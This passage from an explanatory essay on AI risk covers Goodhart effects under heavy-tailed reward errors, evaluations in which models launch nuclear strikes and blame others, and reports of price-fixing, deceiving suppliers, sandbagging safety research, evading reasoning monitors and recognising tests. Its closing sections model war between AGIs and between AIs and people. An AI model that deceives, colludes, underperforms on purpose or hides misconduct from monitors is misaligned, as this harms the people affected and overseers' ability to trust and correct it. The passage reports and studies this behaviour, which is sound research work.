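Suppose each possible plan has a score equal to its true value plus an error. The value and the error are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected true value of a plan with score *U* is then:

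E(*V* | *U*) = *U* × Cov(*U*, *V*) / Var(*U*) = *U* / 2

Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and Var is the variance. On average, half of a high score is real value and the other half is luck. An AI that picks the highest-scoring of 10 plans gains about 1.1 units of true value on average, and one that picks from 1,000 gains about 2.3. The plan picked from 1,000 has an average score of about 4.6, so the AI has badly overrated it, but searching further was still worthwhile.

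The result depends on how often very large errors occur. In the last column of the table, the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which also has a single peak at 0 but produces extreme values far more often. About 1 error in 160 is larger than 100 in size, whereas normally distributed errors would practically never be that large.

| Plans examined | True value of the winner, no errors | True value, normal errors | True value, Cauchy errors |
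|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.006 |

If the errors in plans' scores follow a Cauchy distribution, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans is hardly better than one picked at random. Its score is typically in the hundreds, but almost all of that is error. A cleverer searcher finds a plan that scores higher but is actually worse.

The general result comes from Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call an error heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Let *X* be the error, and suppose that it is independent of the true value *V*. If *X* is heavy-tailed, *V* has a sufficiently lighter tail, and some technical conditions hold, then as the required score *t* rises:

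E(*V* | *V* + *X* ≥ *t*) → E(*V*)

In other words, demanding an ever higher score eventually gains nothing. If the error's tail is light enough and *V* has no upper limit, the expected true value instead rises without limit.

Developers often try to contain such errors by penalising a model for straying too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed. A model can then earn an enormous average score by very occasionally giving a wildly overrated answer, while its overall behaviour hardly changes and it becomes no more useful. Capping the reward prevents this particular failure.

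Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models that were openly available at the time. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, though one model's scores for random text were harder to classify. This is mildly reassuring, but the models were fairly small, and extreme errors are hard to find in a sample. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of true value.

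Readers made the same objection to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier post that the paper builds on. An expert may judge ordinary plans well, but the superhumanly clever manipulation that makes a plan bad could also earn it a high rating. Another reader objected to the word "catastrophic", since a result no better than a random choice leaves people where they started. The authors replied that a superintelligent system might put the whole world into a random state, which would be a catastrophe.

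If the worst plans also have the largest positive errors, optimisation can do harm even without heavy tails. Suppose the errors in the formula above have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with true value. Each extra point of score then goes with a true value that is, on average, a quarter of a point lower. The highest-scoring of 1,000 plans has an average true value of about −1.1, so picking a plan at random would be better.

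In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that value and error are independent. They find that optimisation still raises true value when both are normally distributed and value varies more than error. But they also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors tend to occur with the lowest values, and optimisation drives true value to its minimum.

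Greater capability could improve the measure of a plan's value as well as the search for plans. In the example with independent normal errors, halving the errors would raise the true value of the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans from 2.3 to 2.9. If more capable AI helps people judge plans more accurately, a powerful search becomes safer. If it mainly gets better at finding plans that people will approve, the outcome depends on whether approval still tracks true value among plans more persuasive than any people have seen before. Limiting the reward would not help if people gave the manipulative plan the maximum score and the honest one slightly less.

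## What models do when a task conflicts with avoiding harm

A model's goals are hard to observe when the same action both does its job and avoids harm. If a ceasefire is the best way to win, an adviser that cares about lives will recommend one, and so will an adviser that only wants its employer to win. To tell them apart, researchers give a model a task it can complete only by doing something terrible, and count how often it does so.

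### Twelve models and one catastrophic action

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Deployed!*, tested 12 language models, most released in 2024, each as an autonomous agent in four scenarios. In two, the model acted for a country at war, either to make the country dominant or to resist an invasion. In the other two, it worked in biology, either to win international recognition or to fight a pandemic with genetic technology.

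In every round, the agent writes out its reasoning and picks one action from a short list, such as sending a message or analysing the tactical situation. Exactly one action on the list is catastrophic. In the war scenarios it is a nuclear strike, and in the laboratory it is human gene-editing, a grave breach of ethics that would not obviously kill many people. The agent can ask its supervisor for permission first. The supervisor always refuses, but the agent has full authority to act anyway. A second model, GPT-4o-mini in every run, describes what happens next. Xu and colleagues set it to make the agent's latest action turn out badly 75% of the time. The run ends when the agent takes the catastrophic action or after 30 rounds.

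Each model went through each scenario 100 times, for a total of 4,800 runs. Most of the models took the catastrophic action, in 13% to 99% of runs, and about 72% of these decisions came within the first ten rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently refused to act in the war scenarios.

These rates are per run, and each run gives the agent up to 30 chances to go wrong. Over 30 rounds, a model with a 1 in 200 chance of launching in each round would launch in about 14% of runs, and one with a 1 in 7 chance would launch in 99%. So even the lowest of these rates is alarming for an adviser in a long crisis, although a model with that rate would have chosen correctly in nearly every round.

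In the war scenarios, all but one of the models that acted tended to launch nuclear weapons more often to resist an invasion than to gain dominance. Xu and colleagues suspect that a strike seems more justified when it prevents a loss. Several nuclear powers reserve the right to use these weapons when their survival is at stake, so a model that launched against an invader may have been imitating their policy.

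In runs where the agent had acted without asking, Xu and colleagues then had its superior ask who was responsible. Admitting responsibility would bring a military blockade or a trade embargo. The agent could admit the act, deny it, answer vaguely or blame somebody else. Across more than 9,600 runs, deception rates ranged from 1% to 99%, and blaming somebody else was the most common kind of deception.

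In further runs, GPT-4o's deception rate varied widely with the audience and the penalty for confessing. The model deceived its superior 43.7% of the time, the International Court of Justice 70.6% and the gossip press 95.3%. As the penalty rose from diplomatic condemnation to nuclear retaliation, its deception rate rose from 15.3% to 72.0%.

GPT-4o also took the catastrophic action more often when the action was more likely to work and less often when the harm would be greater, so it gave the harm some weight. But the importance of the task made no clear difference. That is odd for a decision-maker that is supposed to weigh the task against the harm, because it should accept more risk to save a nation than to prevent a power cut.

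### Why the reasoning models broke the trend

Xu and colleagues compared their results with the models' reasoning scores on LiveBench, a public test. Among the eight ordinary models, those with higher scores took the catastrophic action less often, as we would expect if greater capability made such choices less likely. The other four were reasoning models: OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model. They reasoned better still but took the catastrophic action unusually often. Models with stronger reasoning also tended to deceive more and to disobey more, which meant asking for permission, being refused and acting anyway.

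The disobedience result is hard to interpret because an agent that never asks cannot disobey. Suppose one model launches in half its runs without asking anyone, and another always asks and launches in a fifth of its runs. The second is less dangerous, but its disobedience rate is 20% and the first model's is zero. Models had asked first in anywhere from 0% to 80% of their catastrophic runs, so stronger models may have disobeyed more partly because they asked more.

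The reasoning models' high launch rates need another explanation, which may be how they were trained. Developers make reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers to hard problems, and a model gets no reward for deciding that a problem is better left unsolved. It might therefore learn to keep going until it finds something that works. In that case the danger would come from what the developers rewarded, and a model trained differently could reason just as well without that danger. Comparing separate models cannot settle whether training is the cause, but varying how long a single model thinks, as Jaffe and Sherburn did in TasteVal, would come closer.

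The sample is also tiny. Three of the four reasoning models came from OpenAI, so a quirk of that company's safety training could account for most of the break in the trend. The trend among the ordinary models is based on at most eight models, one of which refused outright in half the scenarios.

The test's design may penalise good judgement. Xu and colleagues deliberately made it impossible for the agent to fully achieve its task without neglecting harmlessness or honesty. Suppose the agent starts out thinking it equally likely that harmless actions work and go badly only a quarter of the time, or that they don't work and go badly three-quarters of the time. After three bad results, the odds are 27 to 1 that they don't work. A model that draws this conclusion quickly has a reason for drastic action that a slower model lacks, even if both care equally about the victims. That explains why a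 capable model might launch more often, but it doesn't make launching more acceptable. A capable agent with poor goals poses the same danger outside a test.

The standard version also gave the agent no way to stop. When Xu and colleagues added an option to abandon the decision, GPT-4o took the catastrophic action much less often, though still frequently. Telling GPT-4o that it must have permission before taking the catastrophic action worked better. The supervisor either refused permission or gave no clear answer, and in each scenario the model broke the rule or defied the supervisor no more than 10 times in 1,000 runs.

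Xu and colleagues stress that it happened at all, and 10 in 1,000 is far too many when nuclear weapons are involved. But the size of the drop suggests that much of the original behaviour came from an agent using authority it had been given. A government could withhold that authority, preferably by leaving the system unconnected to the weapons. Because these follow-up runs used only GPT-4o, they don't show whether the reasoning models, which had the worse record, would also have followed the rule.

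### What developers report about newer models

The newest models in *Nuclear Deployed!* date from early 2025. Much of the evidence on later models comes from system cards, in which companies describe their own tests of new models. These tests mostly involve smaller harms, such as lying to a user or exceeding permissions, but they present the same conflict between finishing a task and respecting a limit.

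Among Anthropic's models, greater capability often goes with better conduct. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 behaved better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, but worse than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. One exception is Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that this model was the company's most capable at the time and behaved better than Mythos 5, but slightly worse overall than Opus 5.

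The overall score combines improvements in some behaviours with declines in others. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore an explicit constraint or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. It was more willing than Opus 5 to help people with harmful requests and to believe claims of authorisation that it could not check. It was also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, since it more often followed instructions to state falsehoods that it judged fairly harmless. In a military headquarters, such a model would follow its written orders more faithfully, but a colonel could more easily deceive it by pretending to have the president's approval.

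Anthropic reports that when Mythos 5 took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, its internal activity indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive. This is weak evidence about the model's values, but it fits the earlier point that a system can understand a moral rule without following it.

OpenAI reports a clearer improvement from one generation to the next. It ran GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, through a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, and found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. Tasks from real work are a better basis for this comparison than an invented war because they resemble what the model will do after release.

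Fewer flags could also mean that a model hides its misconduct better. Transformer, a publication about AI, notes that OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that it would probably fail to catch Astra covertly underperforming. OpenAI later found a case of this. SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), an AI-written summary of OpenAI's findings, reports that Astra completed 40% fewer tasks when they were presented as safety research than when they were presented as capabilities work. It invented obstacles and abandoned solutions that worked, without alerting the system that monitored its reasoning. According to the summary, the problem grew during reinforcement learning.

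### Running a vending machine

The company Andon Labs tests how models behave when their only instruction is to make money. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is the bank balance at the end. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. Nobody tells them to cheat, but lying to a supplier or ignoring a customer's complaint can raise the score. Andon Labs has tested successive models this way, so its results show how behavior has changed within the Claude family.

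| Model | Date of results | What Andon Labs observed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Fixed prices with rivals, sent them to expensive suppliers and later denied it |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Fixed prices less often than earlier models, with none of their deceptive tactics |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Fixed prices, lied to a supplier and planned to make a rival dependent on it |
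| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Invented rival quotes, joined schemes to coordinate prices and broke 11 truces |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Did not collude, but deceived suppliers about past prices and agreed terms |

Conduct improved and then worsened across three models. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 congratulated itself when its price-fixing worked. Three months later, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported better alignment and lower earnings. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a return to misconduct. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

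With so few runs, a gap that large in either direction would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 also dealt with the other agents much more often, which Andon Labs suggests may explain the gap. A more active model has more opportunities to do wrong, as does a more trusted one.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, and later proposed similar arrangements anyway. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for the Chinese model Kimi K3. The broken truces are harder to judge, because breaking a price-fixing agreement means breaking a promise but usually benefits customers.

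Andon Labs' results surprised people because Anthropic had reported the opposite five days earlier. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic's release material gave Opus 5 the lowest rate of deception among its recent models and an overall misalignment score of 2.3, better than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. Both sets of results can be correct, because a model may behave well across a broad audit and still behave badly when it has one number to maximise and rivals to beat. A head of government who tells an AI to win a trade war would be giving it that kind of task.

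In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that none of the three models colluded but all of them deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. Opus 5.5 finished with $9,235 on average, less than Opus 5's $11,182. Restraint may have cost it money, as it may have cost Opus 4.8, but restraint doesn't have to lower earnings, since GPT-6 Sol didn't collude either and averaged $14,428.

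### Better values or recognition of the test

When a newer model behaves better in a test, it may have better values, or it may have noticed that it is being tested. The test result can't show which explanation is right, and a model that behaves well only when tested is less safe than one that always behaves well.

Models' ability to recognise tests was already a serious problem in 2025. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The company chose not to publish the full results because the model had often stated that it was in a test (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic no longer trusted the results to represent behaviour in a real emergency. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model recognised a test of finding obscure facts online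 and decrypted the test's answers.

A model can treat a situation as a test without stating this in its output, so Anthropic also looks for signs in its internal activity. An investigator examines the model's internal states during an audit, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and whether this affected a real choice. Both were true in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction.

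A little algebra shows why the direction and size matter. Let *a* be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, *r*₁ its rate of misconduct in those runs and *r*₀ its rate in the others:

Measured rate = *a* × *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *r*₀

People who want to rely on a model need to know *r*₀, because it better predicts what the model will do when it takes a situation to be real. But if *r*₁ is lower than *r*₀, the measured rate will fall whenever *a* rises, even if *r*₀ doesn't change.

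A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a honeypot, a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated about as often with that sentence (53% of runs) as without it (57%), but Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs with it, compared with 34% without it.

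The published numbers fit different assumptions about how often Fable 5.2 recognised the unlabelled task as a test. If it never did, its *r*₀ is 34%, a real improvement on its predecessor's 57%. But suppose it recognised the task in 43% of runs, a figure borrowed from Anthropic's quite different audits, and cheated in only 7% of those. Its *r*₀, the cheating rate in the remaining runs, would then be 54%, and almost none of the improvement would be real.

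The experiment has other weaknesses. peralice ran it in a couple of days, calls it very tentative and tried the extra sentence on only one task. The sentence may also have hinted at what the user wanted, so a model that cheats less once it learns that its conduct matters may just be following instructions better. However, peralice also found that Fable 5.2 cheated far less than Opus 5.5 on most of the honeypots, but lied about its work and exploited weak graders about as often. One would expect this from a model that had learned to recognise traps.

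Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. A person who would never launch a real missile may destroy Europe in a board game, and a model that treats a simulated war as a game may do the same. This could explain some of the launches in *Nuclear Deployed!* and some of the lies to imaginary suppliers. That explanation would be more reassuring if models could reliably tell a game from reality, but Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that nobody has established that they can, according to TechFeed.

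Several accidents in 2026 support Petersson. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' computer systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Most of those transcripts gave the models no opportunity for such a break-in, so the search is better evidence of how rarely the opportunity arose than of how models respond to it.

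The UK AI Security Institute found a much higher rate in a test where it had deliberately switched on internet access. It asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its general releases, and its task was to break into something, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. But the test shows that an AI can cause real harm during an exercise. Military staffs rehearse attacks constantly, and an AI that mistook a real crisis for another rehearsal could cause a catastrophe.

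Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low", but these incidents led it to raise that rating to "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that "low" is still right for the newest model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Observing models at work avoids part of the problem, because a model has less reason to suspect a test when the task is real. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model occasionally worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored responses, always to finish the user's task and with no sign of a separate goal. The rate is far lower than in any of the tests above, mainly because ordinary work seldom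 offers the opportunities to misbehave that a honeypot does. It also covers only office work, and real nuclear crises are too rare for developers to measure a comparable rate in them.

Monitoring can also miss misconduct. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing a hidden side task without detection. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It has also acknowledged that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance, so a low rate of detected misconduct is weaker evidence of good values in a more capable model than in a less capable one.

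## Why capable rivals can still fight

An AI adviser that judged well, never slipped and wanted exactly what its government wanted could still recommend an invasion. In the earlier island dispute, it could do so because a rival would otherwise take the island and threaten the mainland. An equally good adviser on the rival's side would see the war coming and know that its own side would suffer too, so the two advisers ought to find a deal that avoids war. Human governments often fail to find such deals, and some of the explanations political scientists have offered apply however clever the governments are.

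### The bargaining model

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Whatever the result, both sides would have done better to agree on it without fighting.

Suppose states A and B both want a territory worth 1 point, and let x be the share that A ends up with. If they fight, A wins the whole territory with probability p, and the war costs the two sides c_A and c_B. Fighting is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A prefers any deal that gives it more than p − c_A. B keeps 1 − x, so it prefers any deal in which 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c_B, which means that x is less than p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer every deal in this range to war:

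p − c_A < x < p + c_B

The range of splits that both sides prefer to war is as wide as their combined costs of fighting, c_A + c_B, so it exists whenever war costs anything. Suppose the prize is worth 1, A would win with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and the war wastes the other 0.2. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting.

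Neither side needs goodwill for this to work. Fearon assumes only that the territory is divisible, that there is some true probability of victory, and that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their states (he allows that Hitler may have been an exception). Conflicting interests are therefore not enough to explain a war, because A and B can want the same land and still have many deals to choose from.

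The width of the range depends on what the decision-makers care about. A leader who ignores the deaths of others may see war as having no costs. If A's leader does so, the range narrows to between 0.6 and 0.7, and if both leaders do, it shrinks to a single point. A larger prize also narrows the range, because Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of what is at stake. If the territory were worth ten times as much and the destruction stayed the same, the range would run only from 0.59 to 0.61. A contest for lasting control of the most powerful AI could have a similarly narrow range.

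### Secrets and bluffs

A deal can become impossible when the two sides disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chance at 0.8 and B puts A's chance at 0.5, A will accept nothing below 0.7 and B will offer nothing above 0.6. Some of these disagreements come from poor reasoning and would not arise between perfect reasoners with the same information. For example, leaders believe their own propaganda, or two military staffs study the same armies and reach different conclusions because war is complicated.

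Greater capability should help a good deal with this, and Fearon suspected that limits on reasoning may matter more than military secrets. A rational leader who met unexpected defiance would conclude that the enemy was probably stronger than he or she had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way during a crisis.

But a capable adviser cannot make a rival reveal its secrets. Just before their war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about both armies. It was willing to compromise and might have got better terms by revealing how strong it was. But the Russians had no reason to believe a claim of strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped them counter the plan.

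Asking a rival whether it would fight does not help much either. If B could get A to demand less by claiming to be ready for war, B would make the claim whether or not it was true, so A would learn nothing. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, and the German foreign secretary wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its warning more believable by mobilising its army, which a bluffer would hesitate to do, but mobilising can itself cause the war.

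Better intelligence about a rival does not always make war less likely. Suppose A can make one demand, which B must accept or fight. As before, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and its losses from fighting would be 0.1. B's losses from fighting would be 0.1 if it is resolute and 0.3 if it is reluctant. A resolute B will accept a demand of up to 0.7, and a reluctant B will accept up to 0.9. A can demand 0.7 and be sure of peace, or demand 0.9 and fight if B is resolute. Demanding 0.9 gives A more on average whenever B is more likely than not to be reluctant.

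The table shows how often these invented states go to war when A has a spy who reports which kind of rival it faces.

| How often the spy is right | Chance of war if 40% of rivals are reluctant | Chance of war if 60% of rivals are reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| No spy | 0% | 40% |
| 70% | 18% | 12% |
| 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 90% | 6% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

When most rivals are reluctant to fight, A makes bold demands even without a spy, and a good spy helps it avoid some of the wars that would follow. When most are resolute, A is cautious without a spy and never fights. A fairly good spy then gives it the confidence to make bold demands, and some of these go to resolute rivals and lead to war. A still gains on average, so a perfectly rational government would want the spy. An AI that improved a government's estimates could therefore cause wars that a worse-informed government would have avoided.

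Information can even hurt the party that receives it when that party has a rival, a case Good's theorem does not cover. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which a defender can guess which of two equally likely situations it is in, or decline to guess. A wrong guess is disastrous, so the defender declines. The attacker's best reply is the less harmful of its two moves, and the defender gets 3 points. If the attacker knows that an AI will privately tell the defender the answer, it expects a correct guess and switches to its other move, which leaves the defender with 2 points. The defender would be better off if the AI could credibly promise to stay silent, but the attacker would not believe the promise, because once the AI knows the answer, it can help the defender by sharing it.

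Very capable AIs might be much better than governments at proving what they say. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) is a series of posts about conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), roughly AIs that can do most of the work people can. In one post, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton describes how two AGIs could copy themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what the two sides need to reach a deal. Japan could have used something like this to prove its strength without revealing its war plan.

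Being able to prove their strength is sometimes enough to make rivals reveal it. The strongest party does so to get others to give way. The next strongest then has to do the same, or others will think it weaker than it is, and so on. This process can fail if the proof would also expose a weakness that a rival could exploit.

### Promises the stronger side would break

Rivals with no secrets from each other can still have a commitment problem, in which both would gain from a deal but at least one cannot credibly promise to keep it. Fearon's main example is a shift in power.

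Suppose two states are competing for a territory that yields 1 point a year for two years. If they fight in either year, the winner gets everything the territory yields from then on, and each side loses 0.1 points from the fighting. The declining state would win a war this year with probability 0.8, but next year with probability only 0.2. Fighting now is worth 1.5 points to the declining state (0.8 × 2 − 0.1) and 0.3 to the rising one. Both would prefer a deal that gave the declining state 0.8 points each year, since it would then get 1.6 in total and the rising state would get 0.4.

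The rising state would break this deal in the second year, when it would be due only 0.2 but could get 0.7 on average by fighting. It can therefore credibly promise to leave its rival at most 0.3 that year. Even if the rising state gives up the whole territory in the first year, the declining state can expect at most 1.3 in total from peace, so it attacks.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that, in general, peace breaks down in this way when the amount the rising side can secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than a war would waste. In the example, that amount grows by 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7, while a war now would waste only 0.2. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, the rising state could credibly promise to leave it 0.6 next year, and a deal would be possible.

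In the example, better forecasting makes war more likely. A government that did not notice its decline would sign the deal and regret it a year later, while one that forecast its decline accurately would attack at once. As Fearon points out, the declining state fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

AI could cause such a shift between countries. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, imagine that the United States is about to acquire AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, and that its adversaries fear for their survival. The United States could promise not to threaten them, but the reward for breaking the promise might exceed any penalty. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it had the AI. Even a sincere government might lose office, or change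 its mind once it had overwhelming power.

Patell and Guest note that experts disagree enormously about how likely such a preventive war is. Adversaries may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it first, or that it would use the advantage to destroy them. While these doubts last, modest reassurance may be enough to stop them attacking. Patell and Guest suggest, for example, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. But if better forecasts confirmed the adversaries' fears, modest reassurance might no longer be enough.

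An advantage in striking first can also make a deal impossible to keep. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.45 if it struck second, and fighting would again reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A will attack unless the deal gives it at least 0.65, and B will attack if the deal gives A more than 0.55, so no split satisfies both. In general, no deal is stable if the gap between A's two chances of winning is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

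Fearon doubts that the advantage is often this large, since the European powers had lived in peace for years with the weapons they had in July 1914. He thinks the advantage more often narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes secrets and bluffs more dangerous.

More capable AI could widen or narrow the range, depending on what it is good at. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that if AI improves attacks on computer systems without a matching improvement in defence, cyber conflict could become cheaper, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect. A state that cannot tell who attacked it cannot enforce a truce. An AI that mainly helped defenders would widen the range by giving an advantage to the side that strikes second.

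### Prizes that nobody can divide

Some prizes seem impossible to share. The immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which could not be divided between them. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war between rational states but doubts that it often does, because one side can pay the other or give way on another issue, and rivals can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate building contracts among their families.

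Powell argues that this is another commitment problem. Suppose A would win a war for the crown with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce each side's expected payoff by 0.1. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, while a lottery that gives A the crown with probability 0.6 is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Both prefer the lottery before the draw, but the loser may then prefer to fight. Being clever enough to think of the lottery does not help unless something forces the loser to accept the result.

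### Whether AIs could bind themselves

A rising state can sometimes solve its problem by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. Clifton describes an option that only AIs would have, in which two AGIs jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In the two-year example, this successor would give the declining state its 0.8 in the second year even if the rising state had changed its mind.

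If AIs could do this reliably, capability would remove one of the main causes of war. But Clifton gives several reasons why AGIs might still fight. Early ones may be able to start a destructive war before they can design a trustworthy successor or understand how a rival works. Those that can design a successor may fall dangerously behind while doing so. Some AIs may also be so complex that a rival could learn how willing they were to fight only by running computationally demanding simulations, and the rival might not be able to verify that they had told the truth.

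Making AIs only somewhat better at believable commitments could also make matters worse, because they could use the skill to make threats as well as to sign treaties, and could carry out more of those threats. Clifton says that unpublished models by researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, support this possibility. Training may add to the danger if it rewards an AI for beating its opponents and not simply for doing well. Such an AI has a reason to accept a loss if its opponent loses more. It would act as if war were less harmful to it, which narrows the range of deals both sides would accept.

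### War between AIs and people

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to AIs that have roughly human levels of power and goals that conflict with people's. It sets aside vastly stronger AIs because they would have little reason to bargain with people.

Goldstein expects AIs and people to disagree about who would win a war between them. Nobody has fought such a war before, and a score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of the chance of winning one. Uncertainty alone would not prevent a deal, since both sides might be uncertain in the same way. But AIs and people may analyse the same evidence differently, and people who think of AIs as mere tools may assume that humans cannot lose. Even if a more capable AI estimated its own chances correctly, the disagreement would remain unless people believed the estimate.

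Shifts in power look even more serious, because AIs may keep improving, sometimes suddenly. Goldstein thinks some of the most obvious compromises would themselves change the balance of power. Accepting an off switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, while being allowed to improve itself a little would strengthen it. Goldstein therefore proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and measuring them better, so that people and AIs have time to adjust their agreements.

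Wars between people also have limits that might be missing from a war with AIs. Each side may spare the other's cities to protect its own, but an AI might have no cities or civilians. Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each side gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses limited war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Limited war is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to choose it too. Familiar boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, help human enemies form that expectation.

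*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which people either trust an AGI or try to shut it down first, and the AGI either cooperates or fights. If the AGI would gain by fighting people who trusted it, conflict is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. The game gives each side only two moves, so it rules out the kind of deal that Fearon's model shows would be better for both than fighting.

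Even a deal might not be good for people. If an AI had a 98% chance of winning a war that would cost each side 1% of the resources, both would prefer a peaceful split that left people with between 1% and 3%. Mohseni (2026) argues more generally in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which for people may be less than they had before AI existed.

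In Mohseni's model, an AI that does not care about people will leave them as well off as before only if it depends on what they supply, or if they can impose costs that are large compared with what it can produce. Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable. Dependence may not shrink, however, since new tasks for people could keep appearing. Mohseni also cites the opposing argument that an AI with no need for people has less reason to harm them. But if both kinds of leverage disappear, a sufficiently capable AI could take irreversible control of the future without fighting, and with people's agreement.

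### Commitment races

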